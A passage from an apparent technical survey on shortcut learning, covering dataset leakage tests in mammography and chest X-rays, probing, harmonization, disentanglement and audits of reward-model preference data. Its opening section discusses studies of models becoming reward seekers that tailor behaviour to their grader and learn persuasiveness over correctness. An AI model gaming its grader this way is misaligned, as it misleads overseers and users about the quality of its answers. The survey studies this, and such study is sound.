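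This is strong evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on what it had learned about its grader, because the researchers changed only that. It is less certain how general the result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The attempt was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

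The experiment also concerns tastes more than beliefs. The invented graders liked a style of loop or wanted the task finished, but they weren't wrong about any fact. A human simulator also adapts its answers to a judge, but it would have to predict and repeat the judge's mistakes. Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeking model with a flawed grader to pursue what looks correct over what is correct. The same method could test this directly by using documents that describe graders who accept different false answers to the same question.

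### Why such traits spread

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even when the trait isn't rewarded. A simulation for *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded actions only for their quality and included a trait that correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, as the Price equation from evolutionary biology predicts. That equation relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait varies with success.

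How fast a trait spreads also depends on how common it is at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for a common training method that has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the others. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the attempts and its average advantage over the group is *A*, each batch of training raises the behaviour's log-weight, a measure of the model's tendency towards it, by an amount proportional to π × *A*. A behaviour in 40% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 gains ten times as much per batch as one in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2.

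The same reasoning explains how mistaken raters can teach a model to be persuasive. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and half are persuasive, independently of whether they are right, and raters approve them at these rates.

| | Persuasive | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong | 70% | 20% |

Raters approve 75% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, so they are clearly trying to reward the truth. But they approve 80% of persuasive answers and 40% of plain ones, so the incentive to be persuasive is a third stronger than the incentive to be right. If the questions are too hard for the model to get more of them right, training can only make its answers more persuasive. Once every answer is persuasive, approval has risen from 60% to 80% while accuracy is still 50%, and raters approve 70% of the wrong answers instead of 45%. All of this can happen without the model representing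 the raters' beliefs.

Reward-seeking might also spread because working out what the grader wants can earn rewards on all tasks, whereas a habit that suits one kind of task earns them only on that task. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, therefore proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. Varied training is the usual remedy for shortcuts, because a cue such as the scanner stops predicting the label when the data come from many places. But a grader's approval earns reward in every environment, so adding environments doesn't make it a less reliable guide.

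Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into measurable quantities. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models.

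## How can one tell whether a model uses the collection process?

To tell whether its pneumonia model relies on the choice of X-ray machine, a hospital needs to find out whether the machine predicts pneumonia in the hospital's data, whether the model's internal representation contains information about the machine, and whether the model's output depends on that information.

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the next, so each needs its own tests. For example, the networks that Zech and colleagues trained could probably recognise a hospital without relying much on that information.

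### Can the process predict the label?

The easiest test is to train a classifier to predict the label from facts about the collection process alone, and check whether it does better than guessing. This doesn't require a diagnostic model.

Toufah and colleagues did this for six public mammography datasets. Each classifier received one kind of information:

- the image's width, height, pixel count and aspect ratio, which the researchers took from the file header without opening the image;
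- four measures of sharpness, brightness variation and contrast, calculated after resizing every image to the same dimensions;
- the name of the sub-collection that the patient came from;
- the serial number in the patient's identifier.

They planned the tests of dimensions and texture in advance and added the other two as they worked. If an AUC was above 0.60, they would stop work on the dataset until they had investigated it. The threshold is a rule of thumb, but it leaves some room for chance, since four tests came out near 0.50 and no single run of them exceeded 0.557. They left the classifier at its default settings so nobody could object that they had tuned it to find problems.

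The worst result came from KAU-BCMD, a Saudi dataset in which radiologists had graded each mammogram. In the researchers' copy, image dimensions alone separated clear images from suspicious ones with an AUC of 1.0000. Most of the clear images were 2,816 by 3,584 pixels, all the suspicious ones were much smaller, and the two groups had no size in common. Somebody had probably exported or cropped the two groups differently. In a public copy of the dataset, the AUC averaged 0.979 over 20 random divisions of the patients. It fell short of 1 because one patient's four suspicious images had an unusual width, very close to a width that was common among the clear images.

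Resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels removed the differences in dimensions, but texture still gave an AUC of 0.847 in the public copy. Shrinking a large image and a small one to the same size probably leaves them with different sharpness, which a network could detect.

The second dataset, CMMD, comes from China and has labels confirmed by biopsy. All its images have the same dimensions, so the dimensions test gave exactly 0.5. The texture test gave 0.628, which was over the limit. The researchers looked for the cause and found that CMMD combines two sub-collections, in which 51% and 98% of the breasts had cancer. The name of the sub-collection alone predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.775. They dropped the second sub-collection, and the first then passed both planned tests, with 0.500 for dimensions and 0.581 for texture.

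In a later test, the serial number predicted cancer in that sub-collection with an AUC of 0.9926. The list contained long runs of a single diagnosis. Three consecutive tenths of it contained no cancers, and the last two tenths contained almost only cancers.

Toufah and colleagues caution that passing such a test does not prove a dataset is free of leaks. The test detects only leaks that somebody thought to look for. The researchers had already adopted the sub-collection as their clean data when they found this leak. Three other datasets passed every test run on them, but for two of those the only test was the test of dimensions.

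A fail also needs interpreting. In a collection of scanned American films, CBIS-DDSM, the dimensions gave an average AUC of 0.654, but image size there may partly reflect breast size. The result was also below 0.60 on the official test sets for each of the two kinds of lesion, and the researchers decided to judge by the average only after seeing the results. Age predicted cancer in CMMD with an AUC of 0.68, and they deliberately set no limit for it, because age really is associated with breast cancer. It is still a useful figure, since a model must beat it before anyone can credit the model with using the image. (The researchers work for a mammography software company, and two of them are named on a patent application for checks on input data. They have published their code and derived tables.)

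### Is the cue visible to the model?

A model that is given only pixels has no access to a serial number. The order of the list could help it only if the images changed with that order, for instance because the hospital replaced a machine. Toufah and colleagues did not test this.

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measure each recorded attribute's utility, meaning how much it reveals about the label, and its detectability, meaning how much of it a network can recover from the input. If the disease itself changes the image, a network might infer the attribute from signs of the disease, so they train separate networks for patients with and without the disease.

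They applied this to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, some harmless and some cancerous. Both measures run from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information).

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image height were the greatest risks, probably because they indicate the camera or the clinic. The networks recovered the original height even though the researchers had resized every picture. Skin colour and age posed less risk. The networks could detect skin colour fairly easily, but it didn't help predict cancer in this collection. Age did help, but it was hard to detect.

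To test how much a utility as small as 0.05 could affect performance, Drenkow and colleagues stamped an artificial mark on the images, varied how strongly the mark was linked to the label, and trained classifiers on the results. They then reversed the link in the test images. For a mark about as informative as the year, the AUC was roughly 0.2 lower than with the link intact. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and real links rarely reverse completely.

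In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. For example, a missing temperature appeared as a negative number, like the −1 for a missing lactate test.

A real sign of disease would also score high on both measures, so neither can distinguish it from a shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues leave that decision to people who know the field.

### Does the model encode the process?

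Researchers usually test a trained model's representation *h* for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier like those that identified the machine in the liver study:

P(portable machine) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are all that the probe learns. They train the probe on some patients and test it on others.

If the probe does better than guessing, the representation contains information about the machine. But the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the rest of the model may never use that information, which can be left over from earlier processing. The information may also not come from training, as the study of brain-scan sites found.

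A probe may also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on a control task with random answers, which it can learn only by memorising. With scans, a researcher could give each patient a random label and test the probe on other scans of the same patients. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that linear probes tend to be more selective than more complex ones, which is one reason to prefer them.

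If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear formula can't extract, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

Encoding and use can differ greatly even within one network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision model that counts objects, and compared how well probes could read the count from each part of its representation with how much that part affected the answer. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts representing the objects, but those parts had no effect on the output. In the middle layers, the corresponding parts did affect the output, although probes could barely read the count from them.

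Automated tools don't remove this difficulty. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 shortcut detectors on artificial representations. Three always reported a shortcut when there was none. Four others never reported one, however strong it was, because they depend on information that the artificial data lacked, such as how training proceeds.

Requiring at least seven of the twelve detectors to flag a shortcut eliminated the false alarms. Three detectors always flagged one, so the rule in effect required four of the other nine to do so. It also missed a weak shortcut that only five detectors flagged. The tool looks for information about an attribute that the diagnosis doesn't explain, so even unanimous agreement would mostly be evidence that the model encodes the attribute rather than that it uses it.

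### Does the model use the process?

One way to test whether a model uses information it encodes is to erase that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with language models and, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), found that how well a probe can read a property need not correlate with how much the property affects the model's behaviour. The erasure has to be complete, or the model may go on using what remains. It also has to be selective, or the model may get worse only because the erasure damaged something else.

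The other tests treat the model as a black box and change the data.

**Matched test sets.** Auditors can compare a model's AUC on a matched test set with its AUC on a randomly selected one, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures. For hospital records, testing only the predictions made before a recognition proxy serves a similar purpose.

In the earlier hospital example, staff sent 80% of the sick and 10% of the well to the portable machine. Auditors build a test set in which 80% of each group has portable images.

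| What the model uses | AUC, all patients | AUC, matched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the lung | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Machine | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The model that uses both the machine and the patch does worse on the matched set than the patch-only model, because it still ranks many healthy patients with portable images above sick patients with fixed ones. The fall in its AUC from 0.90 to 0.64 shows that it uses the machine. Its AUC is 0.70 when the auditors compare only patients from the same machine, which measures how well it uses the lungs. The patch-only model's score would not change even if that model encoded the machine perfectly.

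If a model's AUC does not fall after matching, this rules out only the variables that the auditors matched on as explanations for its performance. A drop in AUC may be partly due to the matched cases being harder to classify. Matching on symptoms, for example, selects well patients who resemble the sick ones.

When researchers record the same subject in two ways, any difference in the model's output must come from the recording. PairCams does this with photographs, and researchers could also scan the same tissue on two machines. Such pairs are expensive, and repeat X-rays expose patients to radiation. Pairs also can't easily reproduce a cue that reflects the collector's beliefs, because a researcher who photographs everything with both cameras doesn't choose a camera to suit the subject. Editing an existing image is cheaper, as when DeGrave swapped the left–right markers, but the auditor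 must already know which cue to edit.

Auditors can mask the part of each image that contains the disease. If a network trained and tested on masked images does well, the rest of the image predicts the label. To find out whether a network trained on whole images can use the rest, auditors can mask only the test images and check whether it still does well.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks could detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays from Spain when parts of the image were hidden. Networks trained and tested on the same kind of image had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93, including when a box covered the lungs. Predictions from only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.72. Networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs.

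Some of this performance might be based on real signs of disease, since fluid can extend beyond the outline of the lungs. The researchers showed a selection of images to a radiology resident, who found only 2 of 35 conditions in those with the lungs covered. That makes this explanation less likely, although a network may detect faint signs that a person would miss. If a network was trained on whole images, its scores on covered ones are also hard to interpret precisely, because covered images look so different from its training data.

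Masking can miss a cue inside the relevant area. Networks trained on eye photographs without the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, had AUCs of only 0.44 and 0.58, close to chance. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in one group of images, a network trained on the disc alone reached an AUC of 1.0. It was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. A heatmap would not have exposed the problem, because it would have highlighted the correct part of the eye.

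Testing a model at another hospital exposes many batch cues but can miss belief cues. On American X-rays, Sourget's networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, so what they had learned in Spain mostly didn't work there. The networks trained on whole images also got worse, with an AUC of 0.72 for effusion. A drop in performance alone doesn't identify its cause, because the new patients may be different or harder to diagnose.

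Researchers can also select training data so that a cue predicts the label, then test whether networks rely on it. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on breast MRI slices, taking those with tumours only from patients with one property and those without tumours only from patients with another. It then tested the networks on patients in whom property and tumour were not linked.

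| Property linked to tumours | Accuracy with the link | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 71–79% | 77–82% |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99% | 52–55% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery planned | 70–75% | 74–77% |

All four properties predicted the label perfectly in training, but only the magnet completely determined the networks' predictions. The networks evidently detect a difference between the two magnets' images that people can't see. The other properties are presumably harder to detect in a slice. This experiment shows which cues networks are liable to use, but auditors would still have to test whether a finished model uses them.

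### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, deal directly with the gap between encoding and use. They vary how strongly a network encodes an attribute and watch what happens to its errors. Their main example is a network that detects effusion on chest X-rays and may be using the patient's age. Age is a fact about the patient, but the procedure should also work for a scanner or a ward:

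1. Train the network to detect effusion and, through a second output, to predict age. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it encode age less.
2. Repeat this with many factors and random starting points. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and five starting points, which gave 125 networks.
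3. Freeze each network and measure its encoding of age with a linear probe.
4. Measure how much each network's error rates for effusion change with the patient's age.
5. Check whether the networks that encode age more strongly also have more uneven errors.

The original network encoded some information about age. A probe's guesses were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age.

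Brown and colleagues then ran the procedure on three versions of the data. In the original, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without it, and networks that encoded age more strongly had slightly more uneven errors (a correlation of magnitude 0.22). When the researchers removed patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, the magnitude rose to 0.67. They found no significant correlation after removing the gap.

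The comparison between datasets is the clearest evidence that encoding age is not the same as using it. A probe could not have distinguished between networks that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, but their error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the data without an age gap and by 47% in the data with the wide gap.

Uneven errors can also have causes other than a shortcut. A skin model's error rates for acne changed by up to 53% per decade of patient age, and the model encoded age strongly, but varying how strongly it did so made no significant difference to the unevenness (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as a condition looking different in different groups. Because the result was close to significance, it doesn't firmly rule out a shortcut.

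The procedure detects whether a training set-up produces a shortcut, but does not measure how large the effect is. It requires retraining the model many times, and it can mislead if the factors barely change the encoding or if some groups of patients are small. It also needs a record of the attribute, which is easy to get for the scanner but not for the doctor's level of worry, because hospitals do not record it.

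### Auditing a preference dataset

The same three questions apply to the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. The question of encoding matters least here, because a language model that reads a reply will almost certainly represent its length and layout. An audit can therefore skip that question and test first what predicts the raters' choices, then what changes the reward model's scores.

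An auditor can fit a model that sees only the difference in length between the two replies, and test it on new prompts. If the order of the replies is random, guessing is right half the time. The auditor can then repeat this with other simple measures. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and the share of words that repeat the prompt.

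How much a cue improves overall accuracy depends on how often it is available as well as how well it predicts people's choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. When only one reply had a list or similar structure, people chose that reply 65.5% of the time. If 40% of pairs differed in this way, a rule that picked the structured reply in those pairs and guessed in the rest would be right only 56% of the time. An auditor looking only at that figure might miss a fairly strong cue.

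The auditor should also fit all the cues jointly. Long replies tend to have more lists, so either cue can be a proxy for the other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for one cue alone can shift a reward model's reliance to the others.

Another test is to predict which of two replies was chosen, using only which models wrote them. A high score is ambiguous, because better models write better replies. It is more worrying if one model's replies are still preferred when both replies are equally good, for example when both correctly answer the same mathematics question.

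The reward model may add a preference of its own. Malik and colleagues compared the scores that reward models from three model families gave the same replies, and found that each family slightly favoured its own base model's writing. This preference remained when they separated the reward models by training data. They could not control for the quality of the replies, but comparing several reward models on the same replies partly addresses this.

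Testing a model on replies without the prompt is the counterpart of hypothesis-only tests on inference data, but the result is harder to interpret. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt did not improve their predictions of raters' choices from numerical summaries of the text. The researchers suggest that this is because replies often reveal the prompt, as when one begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000, but it could also mean that the raters mostly judged style. In addition, a rude or garbled reply is bad whatever the question was. A high score without the prompt is therefore a reason to look further, but it is less worrying than a high score on a hypothesis-only test.

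One can test what a trained reward model uses by changing one attribute of a reply and scoring it again. Rewriting a reply to add a list may also alter its wording, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each reply to add the attribute, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that the side effects of rewriting would largely cancel. They also asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per attribute.

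The human judgements were essential because they showed which of the models' preferences people shared. People liked lists nearly as much as the models did, so the models' preference for the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs is not by itself evidence of a bias. Reward models disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of these pairs. For vague replies and for unnecessary jargon, they disagreed in more than half. Across all five attributes, having more of the attribute correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and at −0.12 with people's.

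The jargon results also show why the edit is necessary. In the Skywork sample, people chose the reply with more jargon 54.4% of the time, but they liked jargon less when it was the only difference. Experts' answers may contain both more jargon and better content. The experiment's main weaknesses are that language models made the edits and that it used only 100 pairs per attribute.

An auditor should edit in both directions, adding the attribute to the losing reply and removing it from the winning one. The auditor should also record how far the score moves as well as how often it moves, because even a tiny change counts as a win.

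**An auditor can hold out whole raters.** In a random split, the same raters appear in the training and test sets, so a model can score better by learning their personal habits. The auditor can instead train on some raters, test on others, and compare the accuracy with that of a random split of the same size. Lower accuracy on the held-out raters suggests that the model has learned something particular to the raters it trained on, or to the subjects they wrote about. The auditor can then move some of the held-out raters' examples into the training set, as Geva and colleagues did for annotators, and see whether accuracy on the rest recovers. Even if accuracy doesn't fall, the raters may share a habit or a mistaken belief, which this test can't detect.

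### Searching for cues nobody has named

All these tests require a list of cues that the model might be using. Sparse autoencoders can help to write this list. Movva and colleagues used these small networks to describe the difference between two replies in terms of a few active features.

A language model described each feature in words. To check each description, a second model read 300 new pairs of replies and judged which reply in each pair had more of the described feature. The researchers discarded descriptions for which these judgments did not match the feature's actual values. They also compared the features with raters' written reasons, which the method had not used. A rater's reason matched at least one active feature in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for the same number of inactive features.

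Finding the features does not require ratings, so a developer can check what the replies differ on before paying raters. The developer might discover that the replies never differ on the values the developer wants to ask about.

The method is better for finding features the auditor doesn't yet suspect than for measuring ones they do. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing, so an auditor who already suspects length should measure it directly. A feature may also predict raters' choices without causing them, as sustainability probably did in Community Alignment. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model propose reasons for a reward model's preference, limited to ones that a small edit could add or remove, so the auditor can test each one by editing and rescoring.

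| Question | Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the process predict the label? | Classifier given only file, date, length or author | The label leaks, though the link may be legitimate | Leaks nobody thought to test |
| | Input with the relevant part covered or the prompt removed | The rest predicts the label | Cues inside the relevant part |
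| Can a model see the cue? | Predict the attribute from the input | A model could use it | A stronger network might read it |
| Does the model encode it? | Linear probe with a control task | The information is present | It may be present in another form |
| Does the model use it? | Erase the information | Behaviour depends on it, if the erasure was selective | The erasure may be incomplete |
| | Matched test set | The model benefited from the matched variables, unless the cases are harder | Variables nobody recorded |
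| | Paired capture, or edit and rescore | The output responds to the change | Other cues, and strengths not tried |
| | New site | Something does not transfer | Cues that work everywhere |
| | Shortcut testing | Uneven errors depend on the encoding | Weak effects and unrecorded attributes |
| | Held-out raters | The model learned something particular to the raters or their subjects | Habits and mistakes that all raters share |
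| What should the auditor test next? | Sparse autoencoder | A candidate cue | Differences it did not pick out |

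## How can these signals be removed from models of images and records?

A model can use a shortcut only if the cue predicts the label and the model can detect the cue. Remedies either break the link between the cue and the label or hide the cue from the model. The first opportunity to apply a remedy comes before data collection.

### Collecting the data differently

In the hospital with two X-ray machines, the choice of machine would predict nothing if staff used the portable one for everybody or chose by coin toss. The coin toss has the advantage of producing training images from both machines. Similarly, if a hospital ran a test on every patient, or on a random sample, having a result in the records would no longer indicate that a doctor suspected a problem.

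These measures are often impractical. Staff can't move a patient on life support to the radiology department because of a coin toss, and testing everybody costs money and subjects patients to unnecessary procedures. Each measure also removes only one cue, so the staff's opinion would still affect the patient's posture and how often nurses check vital signs.

A cheaper rule is to collect both sick and well patients from every source. *Transformation, normalization and batch effect in the analysis of mass spectrometry data* (2016) recommends designing experiments so that batches don't line up with the groups under comparison. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, give a formula that shows what happens when they do. Suppose researchers compare the average of some measurement in sick and well people, and comparisons within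 a scanner are the only fair ones. A scanner with *s* sick and *w* well people then contributes

ν = 1 / (1/s + 1/w),

and the variance of the estimated difference is inversely proportional to the sum of these contributions. Take 100 sick and 100 well people, divided between two scanners.

| First scanner (sick, well) | Second scanner (sick, well) | Sum of ν | Equivalent balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
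| 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50 | 200 people |
| 90, 10 | 10, 90 | 18 | 72 people |
| 99, 1 | 1, 99 | 2 | 8 people |
| 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 0 | None |

The formula is about averages, but a neural network has a similar problem. It can learn which features are due to the disease only from the well people on the "sick" scanner and the sick people on the other one.

### Matching and reweighting

Most developers have to use data that somebody else collected, but they can discard records until the cue no longer predicts the label. The example hospital had 160 sick and 80 well patients on the portable machine, and 40 sick and 720 well patients on the fixed one. Developers could keep 80 sick and 80 well patients from the portable machine and 40 of each from the fixed one, which would leave 240 of the 1,000 patients.

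Reweighting keeps everybody but makes some patients count for more in training:

weight = number expected if machine and disease were unrelated / actual number.

Since 20% of all patients are sick, 48 of the 240 patients imaged on the portable machine would be sick if sickness were unrelated to the machine. The actual number is 160, so each of them gets a weight of 0.3. The 40 sick patients imaged on the fixed machine get a weight of 3.8 each. After reweighting, 20% of patients are sick on both machines, and a patient with a patch in the lung has a 43% risk of being sick on either, so knowing the machine doesn't help a model predict sickness. However, the model now depends heavily on 40 people and may learn their peculiarities.

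Both methods need a record of the cue, which rules out balancing by the doctor's level of worry.

### Covering the cue

Developers can also crop an image or paint over its markers. This takes little effort and removes the printed word PORTABLE, but the machine still affects how the rest of the image looks. A classifier may still recognise the source after cropping, as with the three mammography collections, and resizing does not reliably prevent this. Cropping may also remove signs of disease near the edge. Deleting test orders from hospital records is also incomplete, because the gaps in the test results remain.

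### Site harmonization

Harmonization tries to remove the scanner's effect on the data. The most common method, ComBat, came from genetics, and researchers now use it on measurements from brain scans, such as the thickness of a region. ComBat first sets aside the effects of known biological variables such as age, then estimates how far each site shifts and stretches each measurement, and reverses those changes (*Robust-ComBat*, 2026; Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, 2024). It treats any difference between sites that the listed variables don't explain as an effect of the scanner.

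Subtracting each site's average removes real disease signal when one site has most of the sick people. Suppose a disease lowers some measurement by 10 units, and two sites with identical scanners each scan the same number of people. If 90% of people at the first site are sick and 10% at the second, the site averages differ by 8 units because of the disease alone. Subtracting those averages shrinks the difference between sick and well people from 10 units to 3.6.

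Nieto and colleagues tested this on real data, including intensive care records. They selected people so that the site strongly predicted the label in both the training and test data. The table gives the AUCs.

| Task | No harmonization | ComBat, label not listed | ComBat, label listed | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from brain scans | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Dementia or mild impairment, from brain scans | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
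| Survival of sepsis, from records | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Some of the fall in the second column may be desirable, since the unharmonized models could use the site as a shortcut. But the same tasks gave AUCs of 0.92, 0.71 and 0.72 without harmonization on data in which site and label were unrelated, so ComBat seems to have removed real signal too. When Nieto and colleagues used ComBat in a model for predicting age, the model predicted the average age for everyone.

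Listing the label among the variables to preserve avoids this loss, but ComBat then requires a new patient's diagnosis before it can process the scan. Listing the label can also create false findings. Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, in which the treatments were spread unevenly over the batches. After ComBat with the treatment listed, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs. When they instead accounted for batches within the statistical test, only 11 did. The counts differed because ComBat corrected the data as if its estimates of the batch effects were exact. A larger study would not fix this, because the overconfidence depends on how unevenly the treatments are spread over the batches.

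PrettYharmonize, a method from Nieto and colleagues, processes each new patient's data once as if the patient were sick and once as if well, and a second model combines the two predictions. On simulated data with no real signal, it cut accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, so it removed most of the site effect (guessing would give 50%). Its score of 0.86 for sepsis is hard to trust because half of the hospitals in that test had only survivors and the other half had only deaths, so a model could have scored well by recognising the hospital.

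*ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) recommends estimating each scanner's effect from healthy people only and then applying the correction to everyone. This assumes that a scanner distorts sick and healthy tissue in the same way, and it requires enough healthy people at each site (the paper cites minimums of 20 and 30 subjects per site). *Nonlinear Lifespan Trajectories of Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes a study that did not use ComBat because one of its three makes of scanner had supplied only 11 scans.

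Harmonization may also leave some of the cue behind. *BatMan* (2022) simulated data in which no measurement was related to survival. When batches and survival were linked in both the training and the test data, models still predicted survival slightly better than chance after ComBat correction.

ComBat was safest for prediction when site and label were unrelated, but in that case no form of harmonization that Nieto and colleagues tried did meaningfully better than pooling the data.

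### Making the cue unreliable during training

Developers can randomly alter each picture every time they use it in training. If a picture's sharpness keeps changing, the network can't rely on sharpness to identify the camera. Stojnić and colleagues trained a standard network on ImageNet with several such alterations. Blurring reduced the network's sensitivity to compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced both sensitivities. On PairCams, the network's loss from same-camera distractors fell from 3.5 percentage points to 1.6.

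Object recognition accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on sketches of the same objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. A medical network might lose more accuracy, because the colour of a mole or the sharp edge of a thin fracture can be the sign of disease.

### Borrowing features from another diagnosis

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) wanted to train a network to detect heart failure using data in which every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every other patient was younger. A network trained directly on these data can succeed by judging age. Its AUC was 0.66 on test patients in whom age and heart failure were unrelated.

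Their remedy was to train the network first on a second diagnosis, pneumonia, using data where it was not linked to age. After pretraining on two large public X-ray collections, they trained the whole network to detect pneumonia. Then they froze everything except the last layer, which combines 1,024 features into one score, and trained that layer on heart failure. The AUC rose to 0.84. The last layer can only combine features that were useful for detecting pneumonia, such as signs of fluid in the lungs, and these apparently contained less information about age. The test set had only 111 patients, so both figures are imprecise, but the method also helped with sex, body mass index, race and pacemakers.

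Training first on the public collections alone helped less, probably because many diagnoses in them are correlated with age. Retraining more of the network also made the results worse. To find out how clean the pneumonia data must be, Jabbour and colleagues blurred the images by slightly different amounts and varied how strongly the blur predicted pneumonia. The method still worked when the blur was a weak predictor, but when it was a strong predictor and easy or moderately easy to detect, the method did little better than training directly on heart failure.

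A developer therefore needs a related diagnosis that the cue does not predict. That may be hard to find when the cue reflects what staff believe about a patient, since staff use the portable machine for patients with many different serious illnesses.

### Separating the diagnosis from the cue

Feature disentanglement divides a network's representation into one part for the diagnosis and another for the cue, and adds a training penalty when the two parts are statistically dependent. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several such penalties with rebalancing, which repeats examples with the rarer combinations of label and cue, and with adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to predict the cue from the representation and the network is trained to make that prediction fail.

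They used three tasks: sorting handwritten digits with line thickness as the cue, detecting fluid around the lungs with the patient's sex as the cue, and detecting drusen (deposits in the eye) with artificial image noise as the cue. The cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. The AUCs below come from test images in which the link between cue and label was reversed. The last two columns are for the lung task.

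| Method | Digits | Lung fluid | Drusen | Sex readable from the diagnosis part | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
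| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |

Penalising distance correlation (a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships) worked best together with rebalancing, and barely helped on the lung task when used alone. Penalising mutual information worked without rebalancing but was slow, taking more than eight hours on the digits.

Müller and Berens suggest that maximum mean discrepancy did badly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that it measures whether the two parts have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. The penalty would be zero even if both parts were identical copies of the cue.

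Plain rebalancing did nearly as well as the best methods on the lung task, although the diagnosis part still contained a fair amount of information about sex. As with the networks that Brown and colleagues tested, a model could encode a cue without using it. The remaining information may matter more in other settings, since rebalancing did clearly worse than the best methods on drusen.

The benefits also depended on how closely the cue was linked to the label. On the digit task, no method helped much until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of images, but on the lung task several methods helped at 70% to 85%. All the methods need a label for the cue during training, and each experiment had only one known cue.

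### Correcting a finished model

Retraining a large image model is expensive, so Stojnić and colleagues also developed a correction for finished ones. It leaves the model frozen and adds a single linear layer, which turns each representation *x* into a new one, f(x), of the same length. At first this layer changes nothing. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the layer fixed and train a linear classifier to predict a picture's compression setting from f(x). The researchers compress the pictures themselves, so they know the right answers.
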